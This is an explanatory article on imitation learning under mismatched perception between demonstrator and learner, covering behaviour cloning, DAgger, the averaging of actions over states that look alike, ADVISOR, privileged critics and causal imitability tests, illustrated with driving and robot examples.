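# What safety knowledge transfers when demonstrator and learner perceive the world differently

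## Background: what the demonstrator, the recording and the learner each perceive

Imitation learning trains a machine on examples of a task done well, instead of relying on hand-written rules or long trial and error. Engineers like it for dangerous tasks because the machine can learn safe behaviour without first having accidents. Most methods assume that the machine receives the same information as the demonstrator, but often it doesn't. For example, if a driver hears a horn and brakes, and a car with cameras but no microphone learns from the recording, its data include the street and the braking but not the horn that caused it.

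Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use this example to show how a learner can go wrong. The learner may attribute the braking to a visible detail that happened to be there, an error called causal confusion. Sometimes other sensors make up for the missing sound, as when side cameras show the car that honked. Kumor and colleagues also write that self-driving cars ignore sound altogether, which is out of date for at least one large fleet. Waymo (2026) fits its cars with external microphones that pick up sirens and railroad crossings, and they often locate a siren before the cameras can see the vehicle. Adding microphones is easier than removing every mismatch between demonstrator and learner, because any two sets of sensors differ somewhere.

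The demonstrator is the person, program or model whose behaviour supplies the examples. Many papers call it the expert or teacher. The learner, also called the imitator or student, is the system that trains on those examples. In robotics, the demonstrator is often a program that reads the exact position of every object from a simulator. Engineers deliberately create this mismatch between what it and the learner perceive because such a program is easier to build than one that works from camera images.

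### State, observation and policy

The state of the world is everything about a situation that affects what happens next. An observation is what an agent's sensors report about that state, often with noise, and the observation space is the set of signals the agent can receive. A policy is a rule that takes observations and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Under partial observability, different states can produce the same observation, and the policy must respond to all of them in the same way. For example, a street with a horn sounding and the same street in silence are different states, but the deaf car receives the same observation in both.

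Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, write this down compactly. Demonstrator and learner each have an observation function that turns the same state s into their own view of it:

- the demonstrator's view is o_D = (c, p_D)
- the learner's view is o_L = (c, p_L)

Here c is the content common to both views, p_D is private to the demonstrator, and p_L is private to the learner. p_D is privileged information, meaning the demonstrator uses it but the learner will not have it when acting. Mammadov and colleagues also assume that p_D and p_L are independent of each other once c is known. This strong assumption rules out the case where the learner's private side camera reveals the horn that only the demonstrator hears.

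### Copying, correcting and inferring

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. Engineers collect observations paired with the demonstrator's actions, then train the learner to predict the action from the observation, much as they would train a program to label photographs. The training data doesn't include what the demonstrator wanted.

Cloning has a well-known weakness even when the demonstrator and learner perceive the same things. The recording covers only the situations the demonstrator got into. A small mistake takes the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its predictions are worse and another mistake is more likely. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs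 with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is the standard form of on-policy training, which means training on situations that the learner's own actions produce. It runs in rounds:

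1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself. In early rounds the demonstrator may take over for a fraction of the steps.
3. For every situation that came up, the demonstrator supplies the action it would have taken.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, the learner trains again on the whole set, and the next round begins.

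After enough rounds, the learner's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about uTε plus a constant, so the gap grows with T and no longer with T². Here ε is the error rate of the best policy available to the learner, measured on the situations that came up during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

Both u and ε matter for safety. If a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can grow in proportion to T, and the improvement over plain cloning disappears. DAgger also doesn't supply information that the learner can't perceive. The demonstrator's correction is "brake" when the horn sounds and "carry on" when it doesn't, but the deaf car receives the same picture in both cases. No policy that uses only the picture can match both corrections, so ε stays above zero however many rounds DAgger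 runs.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to work out what the demonstrator wanted. It looks for a reward, meaning a numerical score for states and actions, under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best possible. The learner then plans its own actions using that score. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, choose between copying actions and inferring a reward by asking which gives the more compact description of the behaviour. A reflex is easy to describe as a mapping from observation to action, while a long journey is easier to describe as a goal plus costs. Actions can't be cloned directly from recordings that show only what happened and not what the demonstrator did with the controls. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats learning from such recordings as a separate category.

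A related method, constraint inference, takes the goal as known and infers which states or actions the demonstrator was avoiding. If the shortest route to the depot passes a school, and a driver always takes a longer route with no other reason to do so, the school street is probably off limits, at least at the time of those trips.

Inferring a demonstrator's aims doesn't get around the problem of mismatched senses, even though aims carry over to new situations better than actions do. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, like behaviour cloning, assumes matching observations. In the deaf car's data, for example, a driver who brakes for no visible reason is hard to tell from a driver who dislikes that stretch of road.

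### Seeing a variable and setting it

Some of the damage comes from treating a recording as if it measured the effects of actions. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use an espresso machine's pressure gauge to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. A gauge reading of zero is good evidence that the boiler has no pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the boiler's pressure. P(Y | X) usually denotes the probability of Y among cases where X happened to take some value, while P(Y | do(X)) denotes the probability of Y after someone fixes X from outside.

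The two differ when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the demonstrator's action and what happens next. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives an example in which confusing them could kill someone. Drones film a highway from above, but the footage does not show indicator lights. A car in the slow lane signals, the driver coming up behind in the fast lane slows down, and the signalling car pulls out. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the unrecorded indicator light to both the following driver's speed and the lane change. A third arrow, from speed to lane change, represents the effect an engineer would like to measure.

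In a simplified version, the light is on exactly when the follower slows down and the other car pulls out. The footage therefore never shows a car pulling out in front of an accelerating one, and P(pulls out | accelerate) is zero. A learner that takes this for the effect of accelerating will conclude that speeding up keeps the lane clear. But if the light is on half the time and the other driver pays no attention to the car behind, the other car will pull out half the time even when the learner accelerates, so P(pulls out | do(accelerate)) is one half.

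The same confusion can arise inside the learner while it is acting. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so in a model built from the expert's record, opening a box predicts a prize with probability 1. That is correct for someone watching the expert, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. A learner without the expert's knowledge has to pick at random. If it treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it will be certain of a prize whichever box it chose, though the real chance is one half. To avoid this error, the learner has to treat its own actions as interventions rather than observations, so that it infers nothing about the boxes from them. Ortega and colleagues have language models in mind as well as robots. A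 model that continues text by well-informed authors can write a confident sentence without having their knowledge, and then take the sentence as evidence that it is true.

### Three sets of sensors

In the highway case, the following driver could see the indicator, and a self-driving car with ordinary cameras probably could too, but the drone could not. Etesami and Geiger therefore distinguish three sets of sensors: the demonstrator's, those that record the demonstration, and the learner's when it acts. They assume that only the sensors differ, and that the world always responds in the same way to a given action in a given state.

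The recording method determines which of the three match. Chernova and Thomaz describe the options for robots in *Robot Learning From Human Teachers*. A person can steer the robot by joystick, or move its arms by hand, while the robot records through its own sensors. A person can also do the task themselves, wearing motion sensors or in front of a camera, but then someone has to translate the person's movements and perceptions into the robot's. They call this the correspondence problem and say that moving the robot's arms by hand largely removes it.

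When a person guides a robot's arm by hand, the robot makes the movements and its sensors record them, but the person still relies on their own senses. Someone guiding the arm past a hot pan can feel the heat, while the robot's log will contain a curved path and no temperature. Recording through the learner's sensors guarantees that the data contain nothing the learner will lack later, but the demonstrator's decisions can still depend on things outside the data.

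### Four cases for any hazard

For a particular hazard at a particular moment, there are four possibilities.

- Both perceive it. A pedestrian crosses in daylight, the driver brakes, and the learner's cameras have the pedestrian in view. Copying has its best chance here, provided the recording also contains the pedestrian.
- Only the demonstrator perceives it. The horn belongs here, and so does the speed limit in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), where a driver adjusts to a limit that the learner has no access to. The recording holds a safe response without its trigger. Osa and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk around an obstacle it cannot sense and then makes the same detour when the obstacle is gone.
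- Only the learner perceives it. A laser scanner picks out someone on an unlit road, and the human driver, who has noticed nothing, drives on at full speed. If the scanner was running during the recording, the data pair a clear warning with the wrong response. If it wasn't, they say nothing about that signal at all.
- Neither perceives it. Black ice on a bridge may look like wet tarmac to a person and a camera alike. No demonstration contains a response to this patch of ice, though a driver who slows on every bridge in winter has shown something useful.

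The demonstrator and the learner can also perceive the same things with different precision. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from cases where the demonstrator reacts to things outside the learner's view. A simulator program that has the exact speed of every car can pass through a narrow gap with little margin. A learner that copies the manoeuvre using rough estimates of those speeds takes a real risk, even though it also perceives every car involved.

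### What a demonstration can carry about safety

Safety knowledge here covers four things that a demonstration may convey. The first is safe actions, such as braking or going around an obstacle. The second is states to avoid, such as being in another car's path. Knowing these states still helps when the learner has to find its own route. The third is the reasons for avoiding them. A driver who avoids a street because children are about to leave school will use it on Sunday, but a learner that knows only that the street is forbidden will not. The fourth is habits of checking and caution, such as looking over a shoulder before changing lanes or slowing down where a parked van blocks the view.

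Habits can easily fail to transfer because a well-informed demonstrator may not need them. One of the test worlds that Mammadov and colleagues built is a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The demonstrator senses all eight cells around it, so its quickest route never involves turning to look. The learner senses only the three cells in front of it and needs to turn often to avoid walking into obstacles. The demonstrator's path is safe for the demonstrator, but copying it won't teach the learner to look around.

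A learner can also acquire some of the four parts without the others. It may copy the braking without the reason for it, or infer the right place to avoid but never check whether the hazard is there. We should therefore ask which of the four parts reach the learner under each mechanism, whether it copies actions, infers constraints or changes what the demonstrator knows.

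## How imitation averages over what the learner cannot see

Suppose the deaf car trains on thousands of streets that look alike, with a horn sounding in a few of them. Its data pair the same picture with two different actions. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out which policy comes out of such data. For each observation, the learner ends up with the average of the demonstrator's policies over all the states that look the same to it:

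π_L(a | o) = Σ_s P(s | o) π_D(a | s)

Here π_D(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and P(s | o) is the fraction of training examples with observation o in which the state is s. The imitation gap is the difference between this average and what the demonstrator does.

The derivation is short. With a fixed list of possible actions, behaviour cloning usually minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the learner gives less probability to the demonstrator's action. For one observation o, the expected penalty is

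−Σ_s P(s | o) Σ_a π_D(a | s) log π_L(a | o)

The learner's policy depends only on o, so log π_L(a | o) is the same for every state in the sum. Summing over states first gives −Σ_a m(a | o) log π_L(a | o), where m is the average in the first formula. This expression is smallest when π_L equals m, by Gibbs' inequality.

The result assumes that the learner can represent any policy over its observations and that training finds the minimum of the loss. It therefore describes the best case for imitation, and more data or a bigger network only brings the learner closer to the average. On-policy training can change the weights P(s | o) because it visits different states, but the learner still learns an average.

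The gap disappears if the demonstrator's extra information makes no difference to its actions. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state the condition that, for any given learner observation, the demonstrator's action must be independent of whatever else it perceives, and they train demonstrators to satisfy it. The problem also occurs with language models. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) describes teacher models that have seen the solution and favour words the learner would hardly consider.

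### A hazard behind one corner in twenty

An invented example shows how much damage averaging can do. A car passes many corners that look identical to its cameras, and 5% of them hide a hazard. A crash carries a penalty of 100. Braking carries a penalty of 1 for lost time and always prevents the crash. The demonstrator knows what is behind each corner, perhaps through a radio link to a roadside camera, and brakes only when there is a hazard. Its expected penalty is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per corner.

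According to the averaging formula, the learner brakes at a random 5% of corners, regardless of where the hazards are. Braking adds an average penalty of 0.05 per corner. The learner meets a hazard without braking at 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of corners, which adds 4.75, for a total of 4.80. If it braked at every corner, the total would be 1.

| Policy | How often it matches the demonstrator | Expected cost per corner |
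|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | 0.05 |
| Always brake | 5% | 1.00 |
| Brake at a random 5% of corners | 90.5% | 4.80 |
| Never brake | 95% | 5.00 |

Of the learner's three possible policies, the ones that match the demonstrator more often lead to worse outcomes, so an engineer who chose the policy that best predicts new demonstrations would pick the worst one. Many systems also take the most probable action at run time instead of sampling one, which here means never braking.

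Without the radio link, the learner can't get its average cost below 1, so 0.95 of its extra cost is unavoidable and comes from the missing information. The remaining 3.80 comes from copying. Braking at every corner is worthwhile once the chance of a hazard exceeds 1%, but behaviour cloning never uses the costs, so the learner would brake at 5% of corners whether a crash cost 100 or 100 million.

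Collecting more examples of hazards helps less than one might expect. If engineers resample the recordings so that half of the corners hide a hazard, the learner brakes half the time, and its cost on real roads falls only to 3.00.

With continuous actions such as speed or steering angle, engineers often train the learner to minimize the squared error between its action and the demonstrator's. For a given observation, the expected squared error of an output v is the variance of the demonstrator's action plus (v − mean action)², so the best output is the mean. Suppose 5% of corners have a hazard that only the demonstrator can see, and the demonstrator takes those at 10 km/h and clear ones at 50 km/h. The learner then takes every corner at 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 48 km/h, a speed the demonstrator never chose. If that is too fast to stop, the learner hits every hazard, which is arguably worse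 than braking at random on 5% of corners, since random braking would avoid one hazard in twenty on average.

### Poisoned doors and a lighthouse

In the corner example, the demonstrator sometimes shows the cautious action, but in Poisoned Doors, a game from Weihs and colleagues, it never does. The player faces N ≥ 3 doors. Door 1 gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which stays the same from game to game and which the player has to find by trial and error. The other doors open without a code. One of them, chosen afresh for each game, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a reward of −2.

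A demonstrator who knows the good door opens it at once. To the learner every game looks the same, so it picks one of the N − 1 free doors at random. It wins 2 with probability 1/(N − 1) and otherwise loses 2, which gives an expected return of

−2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

With four doors this is about −0.67, and it approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. A player who doesn't know the good door does best by entering the code every time, which guarantees a return of 1.

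Further training on reward doesn't easily fix a learner that starts by copying. The version Weihs and colleagues tested had four doors and a code of ten symbols with three options each, or 59,049 possible codes. The learner has to unlearn its preference for the free doors and then find the code by luck.

The other example is a strip of cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts in the middle, the goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent sees only i cells in each direction. A sensible policy is to walk one way until the end comes into view, and turn back if the goal isn't there. The demonstrator knows which end holds the goal and walks straight to it. In states that look the same to the learner, the demonstrator goes left half the time and right half the time, so a learner that imitates it moves left or right with equal probability until it sees an end.

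For N = 10 and a view of one cell, an agent that wanders randomly takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, while one that walks straight takes 19. Walking straight brings an end into view in 9 steps, while a random walk takes 9² = 81 on average. Both then need another 10 steps on average to reach the goal. This calculation assumes that earlier moves in the training data carry no information about the goal, although they would in recordings of the demonstrator's own walks.

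Weihs and colleagues call this world the lighthouse, and they experimented with a two-dimensional version. They varied how far the demonstrator and the learner could see and trained 25 learners for each pairing. Learners typically came close to the best possible result when both saw equally far, and did much worse when the demonstrator saw even a little further. However, the largest mismatches didn't always produce the worst learners. Even when both saw seven cells, only 72% of behaviour-cloning runs and 8% of DAgger runs got within 5% of the best result in 300,000 training steps.

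### An informed demonstrator never shows how to look

If the demonstrator never takes some action in any of the states that look alike to the learner, the average probability of that action is zero, and a perfect copy never takes it either. Copying can change the proportions of the demonstrator's actions but can't add new ones. In the grid with random obstacles, for example, the habit of turning to look is lost this way.

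Weihs and colleagues tested this with a learner that must cross a grid with rivers of lava, where stepping into lava ends the attempt. In one variant, the grid is dark until the learner uses a light switch. The demonstrator computes the shortest path from a complete map, so it moves the same way whether the light is on or off. Its recordings pair black images with perfect moves and never show it using the switch. Pure imitation scored 0 out of 1. On a lit grid, where the demonstrator had the same complete map, imitation scored 0.88, so the demonstrator's map did little harm when the learner could see the lava nearby.

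In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the effect in a more realistic search. They trained a model to find as many objects of a given type, such as chairs, as it could in simulated homes within a limited number of steps. One demonstrator knew where every target was and only had to plan a route. Another knew a room's contents only after entering it, so it had to search, using general statistics about which rooms tend to hold which objects.

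The fully informed demonstrator collected more objects than the searching one, but learners that copied it found only 65.5% of the reachable targets within 2,000 steps, against 72.7% for learners that copied the searching demonstrator. Meher and colleagues argue that the informed routes "never demonstrate a decision made without knowing what lies behind a door". Copying those routes still helped the model considerably, since it had found only 44.8% before this training. The test covered just ten unseen homes, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but those that copied the searcher did better at every step limit tested.

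### Switching between imitation and reward

If copying works in some situations and fails in others, the obvious remedy is to copy only where it works. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, combines imitation with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Its loss is the average over states of

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement-learning loss

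The weight w(s) should be near 1 where the learner could reproduce the demonstrator's action from its own observation, and near 0 where it couldn't. To estimate this, Weihs and colleagues train an additional policy, the auxiliary actor, by imitation alone. Because of averaging, the auxiliary actor spreads its probability over several actions wherever similar-looking states call for different ones. The weight is

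w(s) = exp(−α d)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the auxiliary actor's probabilities are from the demonstrator's in that state. The setting α controls how quickly the weight falls, and they tried values from 4 to 32. If the demonstrator always picks a single action, the formula reduces to the auxiliary actor's probability for that action, raised to the power α. In the lighthouse this probability is one half until an end comes into view. With α = 8 the weight is then 0.004, and the learner relies almost entirely on reward. Once it can see an end, the auxiliary actor can predict the demonstrator's move and the weight rises towards 1.

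The table compares ADVISOR with training on reward alone, imitation alone, and combinations of the two on a fixed schedule. The first four rows show average rewards, and the last two show success rates, as percentages, in detailed 3D simulations of homes.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Fixed combination | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava grid, lit | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
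| Lava grid, switch lights it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava grid, switch lights it for one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Travel to given coordinates | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Find a type of object | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

Reward alone is not enough in the lava grids because random steps almost always end in lava, so a learner without a demonstrator has almost no successes to learn from. In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR presumably succeeds because the demonstrator can still supply the code once the learner has chosen door 1. The code never changes, so the learner can copy it exactly. In the object search, ADVISOR led reward alone by 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training, but reward alone had overtaken it by the end.

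ADVISOR also did well when the demonstrator gave bad advice. When Weihs and colleagues made the demonstrator give random instructions within ten steps of the goal, imitation scored 0.02 on the lava grid and ADVISOR scored 0.94. The auxiliary actor can't predict random instructions, so ADVISOR gives imitation less weight there too.

Rare hazards are harder for ADVISOR. At a clear corner in the earlier example, the auxiliary actor gives carrying on, which is what the demonstrator does, a probability of 95%. With α = 8 the weight on imitation is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so the training still pushes the learner to carry on at most corners. At a hazardous corner the weight is practically zero, even though the two corners look identical to the learner. Weihs and colleagues recognise that this can happen and suggest averaging d over the states that look alike, which would give every corner a weight of about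 0.20. They leave a thorough comparison to future work. Poisoned Doors and the lighthouse don't test the problem, because the demonstrator's choices there are evenly split.

ADVISOR also needs a reward and an environment where the learner can earn it. At the blind corner, the learner has to drive into some hazards before the reward can train it to brake, so this part of the training has to happen in a simulator. Most of the evidence comes from navigation tasks, where a program can quickly compute the shortest path, and Weihs and colleagues say that other uses still need testing.

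### Using hidden information only to score actions

In some states, ADVISOR still has the learner copy a better-informed demonstrator. An alternative is to use the hidden information only to judge the learner's actions. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, as the policy and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. Only the actor runs after training, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have.

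This works because averaging scores gives the right answer, which averaging actions often fails to do. At the blind corner, an informed critic scores braking at −1 whatever lies ahead. It scores carrying on at 0 if the corner is clear and −100 if it isn't. The actor can't tell the corners apart, so it learns from the average of these scores. If one corner in twenty is blocked, that average is −1 for braking and −5 for carrying on, so the actor learns to brake.

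*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. Let h be the learner's history of observations and actions, and i any extra signal that depends on the state. The critic's ideal score, Q(h, i, a), is the expected future reward of action a given h and i. Averaged over the possible values of i for a given h, it equals Q(h, a), the ideal score without the signal. The extra signal therefore doesn't change the average direction in which training moves the policy, even if the signal is the action an informed demonstrator would have taken. A useful signal makes the scores less noisy, which can speed up learning, but the best policy stays the same.

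The critic needs the learner's history as well as the hidden information. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that a critic with access only to the state gives biased scores. The learner's later behavior may depend on what it has observed so far, which the state alone doesn't capture.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, used privileged scoring to teach robots to look for things. Their method maximises the average of

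exp(A(s, z, a)/β) × log π(a | z)

over actions from demonstrations and, in some experiments, the robot's own attempts. Here z summarises what the robot has observed and s is the hidden state. A is the advantage, meaning how much better action a is than the average action in that situation, according to a critic that receives s. A smaller β makes the better actions count for more. Without the exponential factor, the formula would be plain behaviour cloning.

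In one simulated task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to locate an object and pick it up. A learner that copied a fully informed demonstrator plateaued at 80% success. The demonstrator always went straight for the object, and the learner copying it learned to approach the centre of the workspace, which failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. The learner with privileged scoring learned to scan the workspace first and reached 100%.

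Hu and colleagues then tested four search tasks with a real robot arm among shelves and cabinets. During training, the critic received privileged information, the target's outline in the image. The resulting policies scored 73 to 92 out of 100 for search behaviour, compared with 28 to 48 for behaviour cloning. The same method scored 33 to 80 without the outline, so the outline helped beyond what the reward alone provided.

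Finding an object was easier than picking it up. A general-purpose robot policy took over for the grasp, and the robot completed only 40% to 50% of the trials. A hand-written routine that checked every hiding place scored higher on search in two of the four tasks, but it took roughly three to seven times as many steps. Checking every place might be worth the extra time in a safety check.

These robots learned to look because looking led to reward. To learn to check for hazards the same way, a robot would need a reward that penalises hitting them and enough hazards in training for the critic to estimate the penalty.

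### When the gap is small

Robotics engineers often copy well-informed demonstrators successfully, so averaging can't always be this harmful. It does the least damage when the learner can work out what the demonstrator knows. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem that has two states, two observations and two actions. Even with unlimited data, the copy falls short of the best uninformed policy by at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4, where γ measures how well the observations tell the states apart, from 0 to 1, and ε can be arbitrarily small. At γ = 0.5, the guaranteed loss is about an eighth of the largest possible reward. It approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

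They also identify a condition under which copying is efficient, the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the initial state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. A learner that keeps track then knows as much as the demonstrator. For example, a learner that saw a child walk behind a parked van still knows where the child is, provided the child stays there. If the learner misjudges the state at some point in a fraction ε of episodes, it loses on average at most Hε in total reward over H steps, where the reward for each step is at most 1. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

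*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that can almost work out the state. It defines the decodability error at each step as the probability that the learner's best guess about the state is wrong. This equals the average of 1 − max_s b(s), where b(s) is the probability of state s given the learner's history. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the averaged policy loses at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps.

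A learner can be dangerous even when its decodability error is small. At the blind corner, the learner's best guess is that there is no hazard, and that guess is wrong 5% of the time. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 0.10, on a scale where a crash is 1. The actual loss is 0.0475, which is within the bound, but the learner still hits 95% of the hazards.

How errors build up depends on whether the state changes at random. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which each observation fails to identify the state with a small probability δ. If the state changes deterministically, a learner with memory soon becomes almost certain of it, and the total loss stays roughly proportional to δ however long the task lasts. If the state keeps changing at random, old observations become less useful, and the total loss can grow in proportion to δ times the number of steps.

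Song and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids learned to move from the three most recent camera images, while the demonstrator had the exact state. Speeds were hard to recover from the images, especially the limbs' rotation speeds. Without random disturbances, DAgger gave the best results on all three bodies and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Plain behaviour cloning was competitive only on the walker. When random noise was added to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger by a growing margin as the noise increased. Giving DAgger more images per decision didn't help.

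Song and colleagues also found that the demonstrator best trained for a task isn't always the best one to copy. With motor noise of 0.2, learners did better when they copied a demonstrator that had practised with stronger noise. The benefit was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the learner's environment had no noise. They think that practising with noise leads a demonstrator to act similarly in similar states, so a learner that confuses two of those states still does roughly the right thing.

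The finding suggests that, for safety, learners should copy demonstrators that leave a margin for error. Noise favours actions that still work when the movement goes slightly wrong, which a learner with less precise senses also needs. Too much noise can backfire if no action leaves enough room. Song and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept and didn't test tasks where the learner has to seek out information. A margin wouldn't help much at the blind corner, where the demonstrator does opposite things in two situations that look identical to the learner.

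## When other observations can replace the missing one

At the blind corner, nothing in the learner's view depends on the hazard. But often the learner observes something related to the signal it lacks. For example, a learner that can't hear a honk may see the car that honked on a side camera. Researchers in causal inference have worked out when such substitutes are good enough and which observations a learner should use.

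### A test for imitability

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call a task imitable if the recordings determine a policy that performs exactly as well as the demonstrator. Let X be the action and Y the performance, for example 1 for a safe trip and 0 for a crash. The learner never observes Y. Its policy π has to satisfy

P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

The left side is the distribution of performance when the learner acts, and the right side is the distribution when the demonstrator acts. The equation must hold in every possible world that fits the causal diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Engineers therefore need to know which variables influence which, but not how strongly.

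This definition compares only results, whether or not the two behave alike. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that this differs from the usual meaning of imitation, because a learner with different sensors may need quite a different policy to get the same results.

The test has three steps:

1. Delete the arrows that lead out of X. Any connection left between X and Y can't be an effect of the action.
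2. Look for a set Z of variables that the learner will have when it acts and that blocks every remaining path between X and Y.
3. If there is such a set, clone the demonstrator using only the variables in Z, so that π(x | z) = P(x | z). If there isn't, the task is not imitable.

If two variables have a common cause, or one influences the other through a third, including that cause or third variable blocks the path between them. But if they have a common effect, including it opens a path. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated, but if you know the lawn is wet, finding out that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

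Zhang and colleagues prove that a task is imitable if and only if it passes this test. According to *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, engineers only need to try one set, which consists of all available variables that directly or indirectly influence X or Y.

An extra observation can make a learner worse if it is a common effect, meaning that two separate causes influence it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a driver who responds to the speed and tail light of the car in front. The recording leaves out the light but includes the braking of another car on the left. Both the light and the weather influence that braking, and the weather also influences the outcome. A learner that uses the braking therefore picks up a false connection between the driver's action and the outcome. The L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the learner's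 and the driver's distributions of results was 0.0018 when the learner used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when it also used the braking.

Imitability can also depend on the circumstances. If nothing in the learner's view reveals the speed limit, the learner can't match a driver who follows it. In heavy traffic, however, the driver's speed depends on the traffic, not the limit, so cloning works. Engineers could restrict a learner to such conditions, but *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* proves that deciding imitability with exceptions of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

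### The car horn

In Kumor and colleagues' numerical version of the horn example, F, B and S describe the cars in front, behind and to the side. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

- The horn is H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S.
- The driver does what the horn indicates, X = H.
- Performance Y is 1 if X = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, and 0 otherwise.

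The driver always scores 1. A deaf learner with cameras on all sides can calculate F ⊕ B ⊕ S, so it also scores 1. It doesn't need to hear the horn, because the three cars together determine whether the horn sounds.

Without the side camera, the learner can't observe S. If F = 1 and B = 0, the right action is 1 when S = 0 and 0 when S = 1, and each case has probability one half. A learner that chooses 1 with probability q scores q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. The same holds for the other values of F and B, so no policy beats 0.5. The learner has no cautious action available here, whereas at the blind corner it could brake every time.

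Kumor and colleagues chose exclusive or because it makes the missing camera as harmful as possible. A task that fails the test may still be nearly imitable in practice, because failing only means that the learner would do worse than the demonstrator in at least one world consistent with the diagram. In a world where side cars rarely honk, the average loss would be small.

Recorded data can sometimes let the learner match the demonstrator on a task where imitation would otherwise fail. Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded variable that carries the action's entire effect on performance. Suppose braking affects safety only through the distance to the next car, and engineers can calculate from the recording how braking changes this distance. If the demonstrator keeps a long distance 75% of the time, and always braking would do so 95% of the time and never braking 55%, the learner matches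 the demonstrator by braking with probability (0.75 − 0.55)/(0.95 − 0.55) = 0.5. Always braking would presumably be safer still, but the learner can't infer that longer distances are better because it never observes performance.

### Two decisions in a row

With several actions, checking each one separately isn't enough. Causal inference already had a criterion for sequences of actions, the sequential backdoor, but Kumor and colleagues constructed a case that meets it and in which the clone still fails. In their example, U₁ and U₂ are fair coin flips that the learner never sees.

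1. The demonstrator sees U₁ and takes the first action X₁ = U₁.
2. A signal Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ appears, and the learner can see it too.
3. The demonstrator copies the signal, X₂ = Z.
4. Performance is 1 if X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₂, and 0 otherwise.

For the demonstrator, X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ = U₂, so it always scores 1. The learner has to guess its first action. It then needs U₂ to choose the second, but the signal equals U₂ or its opposite with equal probability, depending on the unknown U₁, so the learner can't do better than 0.5.

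The clone chooses X₁ at random and copies the signal Z for its second action, so each action on its own has the same statistics as the demonstrator's. But the clone loses the link between the first action and the signal, which existed because the demonstrator's first action and the signal both depended on U₁. The sequential backdoor test does not detect this loss because it checks the first action with the second treated as fixed from outside, even though the learner's second action will depend on the signal.

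The corrected criterion, the sequential π-backdoor, checks each action in a diagram where all later actions already follow the learner's policy. Each action then has to meet one of two conditions:

- the observations chosen for it block every path to performance that isn't an effect of the action
- the action no longer has any influence on performance.

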